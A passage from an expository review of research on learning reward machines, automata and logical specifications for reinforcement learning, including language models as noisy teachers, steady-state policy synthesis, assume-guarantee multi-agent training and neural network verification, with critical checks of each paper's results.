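| Deliver coffee, avoiding decorations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Patrol an office repeatedly | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Gather wood, string and stone, then build a spear | 100% | 0% | 5% |

The comparison is uneven, since only the new method had a model of the environment. Topper and colleagues credit the new method's success to its extra equivalence checks. These checks suited the tasks. The spear needs four events, so a test of all words up to length five includes successful ones. If success needed six events, every word in the test would earn 0, and a candidate that rejects everything would pass. Longer tests quickly require much more computation, because ten possible labels give 100,000 words of length five.

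In *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Dohmen, Topper and colleagues (2022) dropped the assumption that the model is known and allowed rewards to be random. In their example, an agent earns 1 for taking coffee to an office, but one time in ten the coffee machine produces weak coffee and the delivery earns 0. A probabilistic reward machine can represent this because its transitions have probabilities.

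Here the agent uses RL to answer the queries. For a membership query, the algorithm builds a small temporary reward machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the next label in the queried word appears. Q-learning then trains the agent to produce the word, while the algorithm records the real rewards. The table holds counts of rewards instead of yes-or-no answers, and two rows count as different only if their frequencies differ by more than sampling error explains. For an equivalence query, the agent learns with the candidate machine and looks for a sequence of labels and rewards that the candidate rules out. If it finds none in a set number of episodes, the algorithm accepts the candidate.

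Dohmen and colleagues proved that the candidates converge with probability one to a machine that is correct on every sequence the environment can produce. This requires episodes of at least k² + 1 steps, where k is the number of states in the true machine. The result holds in the limit and gives no bound on how long learning takes. They also proved that a probabilistic machine can be replaced with a deterministic one, which may be exponentially larger. They argue that this increase is necessary, but their theorem does not rule out a smaller replacement.

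On the coffee task, the algorithm learned a machine that rewards 91% of deliveries, where the true rate is 90%. It reduced the original five states to four by moving the chance event from the coffee machine to the office, where the agent first sees its effect. Other small problems took less than a minute on a laptop. The team did not compare the algorithm with any others. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of states in the machine, and it performed poorly when some labels were rare, because it could not distinguish impossible sequences from ones that had not yet occurred.

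Both 2022 papers acknowledge grants from the National Science Foundation and the Air Force (through AFRL and AFOSR). The average-reward papers list only civilian funders.

### Learning from demonstrations

An expert may know how to do a task without being able to state the rule. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward that explains an expert's behaviour. In *LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues (2021) infer an LTL formula instead, because a person can read a formula more easily than a table of numbers. A short version of the paper appeared at the AAMAS conference in 2023.

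The method takes a set of good traces and a set of bad ones, each a finite sequence of labels, and finds a formula that every good trace satisfies and every bad trace violates. Many formulas usually fit, so the team restricts the search to those built from F, G and the Boolean connectives, and ranks them by a score. A formula scores higher when more of the trace supports it. One discount factor, α, reduces the score for evidence that comes late in the trace, and another, β, reduces it for each extra operator.

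In the experiments, α was about 0.37 and β was 0.8. For a trace of three steps at A, the formula *a* scores 1, F *a* scores 0.8, and G *a* scores 0.8 × (1 + 0.37 + 0.14), or about 1.2. G *a*, which describes the whole trace, scores highest of the three, as intended. But GG *a*, which means the same as G *a*, scores about 1.37. The scoring does not always favour the simpler formula at these settings, so the user's limit on formula depth matters.

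The team wrote two main search methods. The first uses a constraint solver on the whole problem and is guaranteed to find a formula of the chosen depth if one exists. The second builds formulas from single labels, discarding unpromising ones as it goes. It is about a thousand times faster but can miss the answer.

To test the methods, the team generated random 10 × 10 grids and produced 1,000 good and 1,000 bad traces for each of several known formulas. They then planned with the recovered formula and measured how far the resulting behaviour fell short under the true formula. The mean error was 0.031 for the solver and 0.037 for the faster search, compared with 0.112 for an earlier tool, Traces2LTL. Part of that gap arises because Traces2LTL does not rank its answers. The team therefore averaged over five of them, and in several cases one of the five was exactly right.

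The "expert" in this test was a program that moved at random within the limits of a known automaton. A human expert's behavior would be less varied and would rarely include 1,000 failures. In separate timing tests, the faster search recovered only the three simplest of eight formulas and returned different formulas for the other five. One true requirement was "after *q*, *p* never happens again". The search returned "*q* never holds, or *p* is false at some point", which permits almost anything and so would be useless as a safety requirement.

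Velasquez continued this line of research without Trivedi. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer reward machines directly from expert behaviour.

### A teacher that makes mistakes

A language model can serve as a third kind of teacher. If a designer describes the requirement in English, the model can judge whether a given word satisfies it. But the model will sometimes be wrong, and L* cannot correct for wrong answers. In *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024) proposed a framework in which membership answers may be wrong but equivalence answers are always right. Their first algorithm used a second learner to correct stored answers that conflicted with counterexamples. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning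 of Regular Languages with Class Query*, keep the framework and introduce a new algorithm, CAPAL.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps only if the model is right more than half the time on that question. If it is right only 40% of the time, more samples make the majority more likely to be wrong: the probability that it is correct is 0.35 with three answers, 0.25 with 11, and about 0.02 with 101. Chen and colleagues call this a persistent error. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether various binary numbers were divisible by three, 30 times for each number, and on several numbers it was wrong more often than right.

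CAPAL therefore stores the first answer and spends its effort on comparing prefixes, which are the beginnings of words. Two prefixes lead to the same state if, whatever suffix follows, both resulting words succeed or both fail. With a perfect teacher, a single disagreement would prove the states different. With an error rate η, the answers for two prefixes of the same state still disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η). At η = 0.1 this is 0.18. CAPAL adds a tolerance for sampling error,

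τ = √(ln(2/α) / 2m),

where m is the number of suffixes and α is now the accepted risk of wrongly separating two prefixes of the same state. With 200 suffixes and α = 0.05, τ is about 0.096. The threshold is then about 0.276, so CAPAL treats the prefixes as the same state if they disagree on at most 55 of the 200 suffixes.

The test can miss real differences. If two states truly differ on a fraction d of the suffixes, the expected disagreement at this error rate is 0.18 + 0.64d, which exceeds the threshold only when d is above 0.15. To separate states that differ on 1% of suffixes, CAPAL would need about 45,000 suffixes. The calculation also assumes that errors on different words are independent, but a language model that misinterprets the description will probably make related errors on many words.

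In the paper's worked example, CAPAL compares prefixes on only eight or nine suffixes, with a threshold of 0.3. A cap on the tolerance allows this low threshold but weakens the statistical guarantee. At an error rate of 0.1, two prefixes that lead to the same state would fail an eight-suffix test about 16% of the time.

Equivalence queries then correct errors left by the membership queries. In the worked example, the target language consists of words with an even number of *a*'s. The teacher wrongly accepts *a*, so the first candidate has the right two states but accepts in both. The equivalence oracle returns *a* as a counterexample, CAPAL corrects the label, and the second candidate is right. To limit queries, CAPAL uses a decision tree to store the suffixes that distinguish known states, and needs at most n − 1 suffixes for n states. Chen and colleagues proved that, with a perfect equivalence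 oracle and an error rate below one half, CAPAL finds the exact language with high probability, and that the number of equivalence queries grows in proportion to n.

### What the experiments measured

The main experiments prompted GPT-4o in five ways. The baseline asked for a direct answer, and the second asked the model to reason first. Two more added either a check of the reasoning or a comparison with similar known words. In the last, the model wrote a short program from the description, which then answered every query. The table gives the share of DFAs that each algorithm learned exactly. LearnAnyway is an older method that overwrites wrong answers with counterexamples.

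| Way of asking | Error rate | L* | LearnAnyway | CAPAL | Model calls per DFA (CAPAL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15.6% | 0.071 | 0.107 | 0.250 | 43.75 |
| Reasoning | 6.8% | 0.393 | 0.500 | 0.571 | 30.93 |
| Reasoning and check | 4.4% | 0.429 | 0.714 | 0.679 | 28.96 |
| Reasoning and similar words | 4.7% | 0.536 | 0.714 | 0.821 | 29.14 |
| Program | 1.3% | 0.678 | 0.786 | 0.928 | 1 |

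CAPAL did best in four of five rows, but the way of asking mattered more than the algorithm. Plain L* with a program learned more DFAs than CAPAL with ordinary reasoning.

The table almost certainly covers only 28 textbook DFAs, although the paper describes a set of 200 drawn from a textbook, RegexLib (an online library of text patterns) and KB13 (a collection of patterns with English descriptions). The paper gives no separate results for RegexLib or KB13. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/28, which is impossible for shares of 200. The 2024 preprint used 28 textbook DFAs and reported the same error rates and L* accuracies for the first four ways of asking. If the table does cover those 28, CAPAL's lead over LearnAnyway in the last row is 26 DFAs to 22.

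The paper does not explain the two failures in that row, even though the theorem implies that CAPAL should almost always succeed. A query limit (the preprint stopped at 50) or related errors in the generated programs could be responsible. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones would probably make far fewer mistakes on such simple languages.

### Who can supply a perfect equivalence oracle?

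In these experiments the researchers already had the correct DFA, so the oracle could easily check a candidate, but a user who had that DFA would not need to learn it. CAPAL's final answer is guaranteed to be correct because the oracle has certified it.

Chen and colleagues suggest using a simulator to look for trajectories on which the candidate is wrong. In their example, a designer describes the driving conventions of a new city in English, and a language model judges the trajectories that a driving simulator produces. But the simulator computes where the cars go, so unless somebody has already programmed the conventions into it, a person or the fallible language model has to decide whether a manoeuvre is allowed.

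Random testing is the usual substitute. A candidate that is wrong on one word in a thousand passes 1,000 random tests with probability 0.37, even if every test has a correct label. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) reports that, on automata describing bugs in Java programs, randomised testing sometimes missed a counterexample and the learner accepted a model that was too small.

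Chen and colleagues tested an imperfect oracle, one that overlooked a wrong candidate up to 10% of the time. CAPAL's accuracy was typically 80–95%. When it asked the oracle up to four times before accepting a candidate, accuracy returned to nearly 100%, since four independent failures at 10% have a probability of 1 in 10,000. But failures may not be independent. A simulator that cannot produce a snowstorm will miss every counterexample that involves snow, however often the learner asks. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection to asking a language model repeatedly.

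Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2025), in *L∗LM*, also use a language model to answer membership queries, but they use no equivalence oracle. Their learner finds two small DFAs that fit all the answers so far and asks about a word that only one of them accepts. If the model answers "unsure", the learner asks something else. Expert demonstrations fill some of the gaps. In one example, the description includes instructions to avoid lava and reach a charger but omits the rule that a wet robot must dry off first. The learner gets the missing rule from a demonstration in which the robot slips into water and makes a detour to dry off. The resulting DFA always fits the labelled examples but is not guaranteed to be the intended one.

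The two teams disagree about whether to use model-written code as a teacher. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reject it because it may be unsafe to run, may crash, and may include invented rules where the description is incomplete. CAPAL got its best results from such code, but it used complete textbook descriptions, such as "an even number of *a*'s". Those results therefore do not address the objection about incomplete descriptions, and a designer with an unwritten requirement is likely to have one.

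### The claim about alignment

The 2026 paper presents learned automata as a way to align AI systems with what people want. It describes formal artefacts as "expressive enough to capture the richness of human values", and suggests using a learned DFA as a reward machine or as a shield that blocks unsafe actions. The experiments support a much narrower claim, that a language model and an exact checker can recover a small automaton from a clear definition. They don't involve human preferences, ambiguous instructions or an agent trained with the learned automaton.

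A later paper, *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026), comes closer. It uses CAPAL to turn English instructions into DFAs for an agent in Minecraft, with GPT-5.5 answering the membership queries. Running the agent replaces the perfect oracle. If the DFA accepts a sequence of events but the agent has not achieved its goal, that sequence becomes a counterexample. When the meaning of a constraint is unclear, a person can supply counterexamples.

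One instruction was to keep collecting diamonds but sleep at night. The system learned one DFA for the task and another for the constraint, and combined them into a controller that accepts only what both accept. It found a diamond and obeyed the constraint in all five trials. Voyager and CodeAct, two other agents that write their own programs, never did both in the same trial, even with added checks on the night-time rule. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%.

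Chen and colleagues guarantee only that the combined controller obeys the learned constraint exactly, and that constraint may not match the instruction. If the system leaves out a relevant label when it chooses the alphabet, the DFA cannot express that part of the instruction, and a trial run may still succeed without anyone noticing the omission.

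## Do the methods extend to long-run limits, systems with many parts and neural networks?

A robot can satisfy the patrol requirement GF *a* ∧ GF *b* and still spend 99% of its time on its charger, because the formula puts no limit on the time between visits. A steady-state constraint can rule this out by setting a lower or upper bound on the long-run share of time that an agent spends in given states.

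### Limits on long-run behaviour

Velasquez (2019), in *Steady-State Policy Synthesis for Verifiable Control*, studied these constraints without a logical requirement. He showed that linear programming finds, in polynomial time, a policy that maximises reward within the bounds, and solved examples with more than 10,000 states. Such a policy may choose between actions at random, with set probabilities. If the policy has to be deterministic, the problem is NP-hard.

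In 2022 Velasquez and colleagues added an omega-regular requirement and looked for deterministic policies. Their method works on the product of the environment and a Rabin automaton, and it has two main kinds of unknown. For each product state s and action u, x(s, u) is the long-run share of steps on which the agent is in s and takes u. The second unknown, π(s, u), is 1 if the policy takes u in s and 0 if it doesn't. The main constraints are:

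- The shares add up to 1.
- The agent enters each state as often as it leaves it: Σ x(s′, u) = Σ x(s, u) P(s′ | s, u), where the first sum is over actions and the second is over all states and actions.
- The policy takes exactly one action in each state, and x(s, u) ≤ π(s, u), so the agent spends no time on actions it never chooses.
- For each steady-state constraint, the total share of the named states lies between the two bounds.
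- For at least one of the automaton's pairs of state sets, the agent spends no time in the first set in the long run and some time in the second.

The result is an integer linear program, because the constraints are linear and some unknowns can only be 0 or 1. The full program has sixteen groups of constraints. Some of them ensure that the agent can reach the states where it is supposed to settle, since a loop in a room the agent can never enter would still satisfy the balance equations.

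A two-state example shows how the requirement and the bounds interact. A robot starts at a charging dock and can drive to site B, but each attempt to leave the dock succeeds only half the time. Driving back from B always succeeds, and the robot can wait in either place. It must visit B infinitely often (GF *b*) and spend at least 60% of its time at the dock. A one-state automaton can check GF *b*, so the product has the same two states as the environment.

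| At the dock | At B | Share of time at the dock | GF *b* | At least 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave | return | 2/3 | yes | yes |
| leave | wait | 0 | yes | no |
| wait | either | 1 | no | yes |

In the first row, the balance equation for the dock is x(dock) = ½ x(dock) + x(B). The two shares add up to 1, so x(dock) = 2/3 and x(B) = 1/3. The policy in this row is the only deterministic one that meets both demands.

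If the owner instead wants the robot at the dock between 40% and 60% of the time, no row of the table qualifies, but a random policy does. If the robot tosses a fair coin at B to decide whether to return, it spends exactly half its time in each place. Requiring a deterministic policy can therefore rule out every solution, and it also makes the search harder. The team proved that their version of the problem is NP-complete, whereas Křetínský (2021), in *LTL-Constrained Steady-State Policy Synthesis*, gave a polynomial-time method for random policies. However, a deterministic controller is easier to inspect, and its decisions are repeatable.

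The team tested the program on grids from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 cells, and the solver took at most a few minutes. This is far faster than trying every deterministic policy, since a grid of 256 cells with four moves in each has about 10¹⁵⁴ of them. But 256 cells is still small compared with the 10,000 states that Velasquez handled in 2019 with random policies.

The method takes the transition probabilities as given, so any error in them affects the result. If the latch really opened 80% of the time, the policy in the first row would keep the robot at the dock only 56% of the time, which violates the 60% bound. The logical part of the guarantee is also limited. In one of the team's examples, the policy satisfies the requirement only with non-zero probability, which is much weaker than satisfying it with the highest possible probability.

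### Training the parts of a large system separately

Even with a perfect model, the product becomes too large when a system has many parts. Nine road junctions with ten states each have a billion joint states. A central controller would also have to receive the full state of every junction at every step. If each controller sees only part of the system, finding the best set of controllers is NP-hard for tasks with a fixed deadline and undecidable for tasks without one.

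In their work on assume-guarantee RL, Kazemi and colleagues therefore looked for controllers with a provable minimum performance rather than optimal ones. Each component learns to meet its own requirement, which a DFA checks, on the assumption that its neighbours meet theirs. During operation, it observes its own state and its neighbours' labels, but not their exact states. A traffic light, for example, observes only whether a neighbouring light has fewer than 10 cars waiting, 10 to 20, or more than 20.

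Training is a game against an imaginary opponent who controls the neighbours. At each step:

1. The opponent chooses a label for the neighbour, such as "10 to 20 cars".
2. The controller sees the label and chooses an action.
3. The opponent chooses the neighbour's exact state, which must fit the label. It might pick 20 cars if that is the worst number for the controller.

The algorithm, minimax-Q learning, works like Q-learning except that it takes the highest value where the controller moves and the lowest where the opponent moves. It doesn't need the transition probabilities, but the team assumes the learner can simulate each component freely. A rough model of what the neighbours can do, if available, restricts the opponent's moves and makes the game less pessimistic.

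This reasoning could be circular. Suppose each light is guaranteed to keep its queue short provided that its neighbours do. If every queue is long, no guarantee has been violated, but the system has failed. For safety requirements, induction over time removes the problem. All queues are short at the start, and if all are short at one step, each light can rely on its neighbours' current queues to keep its own short at the next. No guarantee then depends on another guarantee about the same step.

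Kazemi and colleagues extended this argument to probabilities and to other requirements that a DFA can check. Let v₁ and v₂ be the probabilities of success that two controllers can secure against their opponents. Then

P(both succeed) ≥ v₁ × v₂.

The proof uses induction on the number of steps left. Once the current states and actions are fixed, the two components move independently, so their probabilities multiply. Replacing the real neighbour with the worst possible one can only lower each factor. The team proves the bound for two components and states that it extends directly to larger networks.

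The paper also restates the bound in a simpler form, in which the neighbour's whole run is fixed in advance and only successful runs count. This form is too strong. Suppose two components each toss a fair coin, and the first succeeds if the coins match while the second succeeds if they differ. For any fixed successful run of the second component, the first matches its coin with probability ½, and the same holds the other way round. The restated bound therefore implies that both succeed with probability at least ¼, but they can never both succeed. The original bound still holds because its opponent can react at every step. The opponent sees how the component's coin landed and picks the side that makes the component fail, so both factors are 0. Minimax-Q solves this reactive game, so the mistake does not affect the training method.

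### When the bound is loose

The product shrinks quickly as the number of components grows. If each of nine lights can guarantee 0.99, the bound for the network is 0.91, and if each can guarantee 0.95, it is 0.63. Each factor also assumes the worst neighbours for its component, although a single run can rarely be the worst for every component at once. If the components cannot communicate, the opponent may place the neighbours anywhere, which weakens the bound further.

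One of the team's case studies shows how large the gap can be. Sixteen rooms, each with a heater, form a circle. Over 40 steps, every room must stay between 17 and 23 degrees and must at some point be between 21 and 22. Heat flows easily between neighbouring rooms. By the team's temperature formula, if all the rooms are at 20 degrees and every heater is on full, each room reaches about 21.8 at the next step, inside the target band. But if a room's neighbours are at 17 and 21, it can reach at most 20.96, even with its heater on full.

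In the worst case, a room's two neighbours could therefore stay at 17 degrees except when they visit the target band, each at a different time. Both would meet their own requirements, but a room that started below 21 degrees would never reach the band. Unless the rough model rules out this behaviour, that room's factor is 0, and so is the bound for the whole building. In practice, the rooms would probably warm up together and all meet their requirements.

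### What the assume-guarantee experiments found

The team ran three case studies on a laptop.

| Case study | Task | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents on a 4 × 3 grid | Swap places without colliding | 10 minutes |
| Sixteen heated rooms | Stay within limits and visit the target band | 10 minutes |
| Nine traffic lights | Keep at most 20 cars waiting at each for 100 steps | 100 minutes |

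On the grid, where movement is deterministic, the agents learned to pass each other on opposite sides and succeeded every time. For the rooms and the lights, the team used a neural version of minimax-Q, but the convergence theorem covers only the tabular version. They estimated the probability of success from 1,000 simulated runs at each stage of training. The simulations are therefore evidence that the controllers work, but they do not test the bound.

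Training times were short largely because the components in each of the three studies are alike, so the team could train one controller and copy it. The rooms, for instance, needed training with only three agents. A network of sixteen different rooms would need sixteen rounds of training. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026), which cites the work of Kazemi and colleagues, addresses agents that differ.

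### Checking a trained neural network

When a controller is a neural network, an engineer may want to know which outputs it can produce for a whole range of inputs. *The Octatope Abstract Domain for Verification of Neural Networks* (Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this question for networks that are already trained, and involves no RL.

An exact method follows the set of possible values through the network layer by layer. At each neuron, it must check whether the input can take both positive and negative values, which usually means solving a linear program. Checking a simpler shape that encloses the set often gives the answer with less computation. Zonotopes, which are stretched and sheared boxes, are fast to check but fit loosely. Octatopes fit more tightly because they also limit sums and differences of pairs of variables. Hexatopes limit only differences and fall between the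 two.

The team tested the shapes on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The table counts the linear programs for one network.

| Shape | To check neurons | To tighten the shape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 |
| Zonotope | 3,382 | 12,765 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 |

Octatopes saved the most work on neurons, but tightening them took more work than they saved, so on all seven benchmarks they needed more linear programs in total than using no shape. In theory, a faster network-flow algorithm can optimise over these shapes, but the version the team tried was about 11 times slower than a commercial linear-programming solver. *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* (Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) treats hexatopes more fully but reports the same measurements and no overall speedup. The US Air Force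 and Navy helped fund both papers.

### What each method needs and guarantees

The average-reward method can learn in an unknown environment if that environment is communicating. The three methods here rest on different knowledge.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state synthesis | Every transition probability | A deterministic policy that keeps within the time limits and has a positive probability of satisfying the logical requirement |
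| Assume-guarantee RL | A simulator of each component, and the neighbours' labels during operation | A minimum probability that all components succeed, if learning has solved each game |
| Octatopes and hexatopes | The network's weights and a set of inputs, but no model of the environment | With the exact method, the full range of outputs for those inputs |
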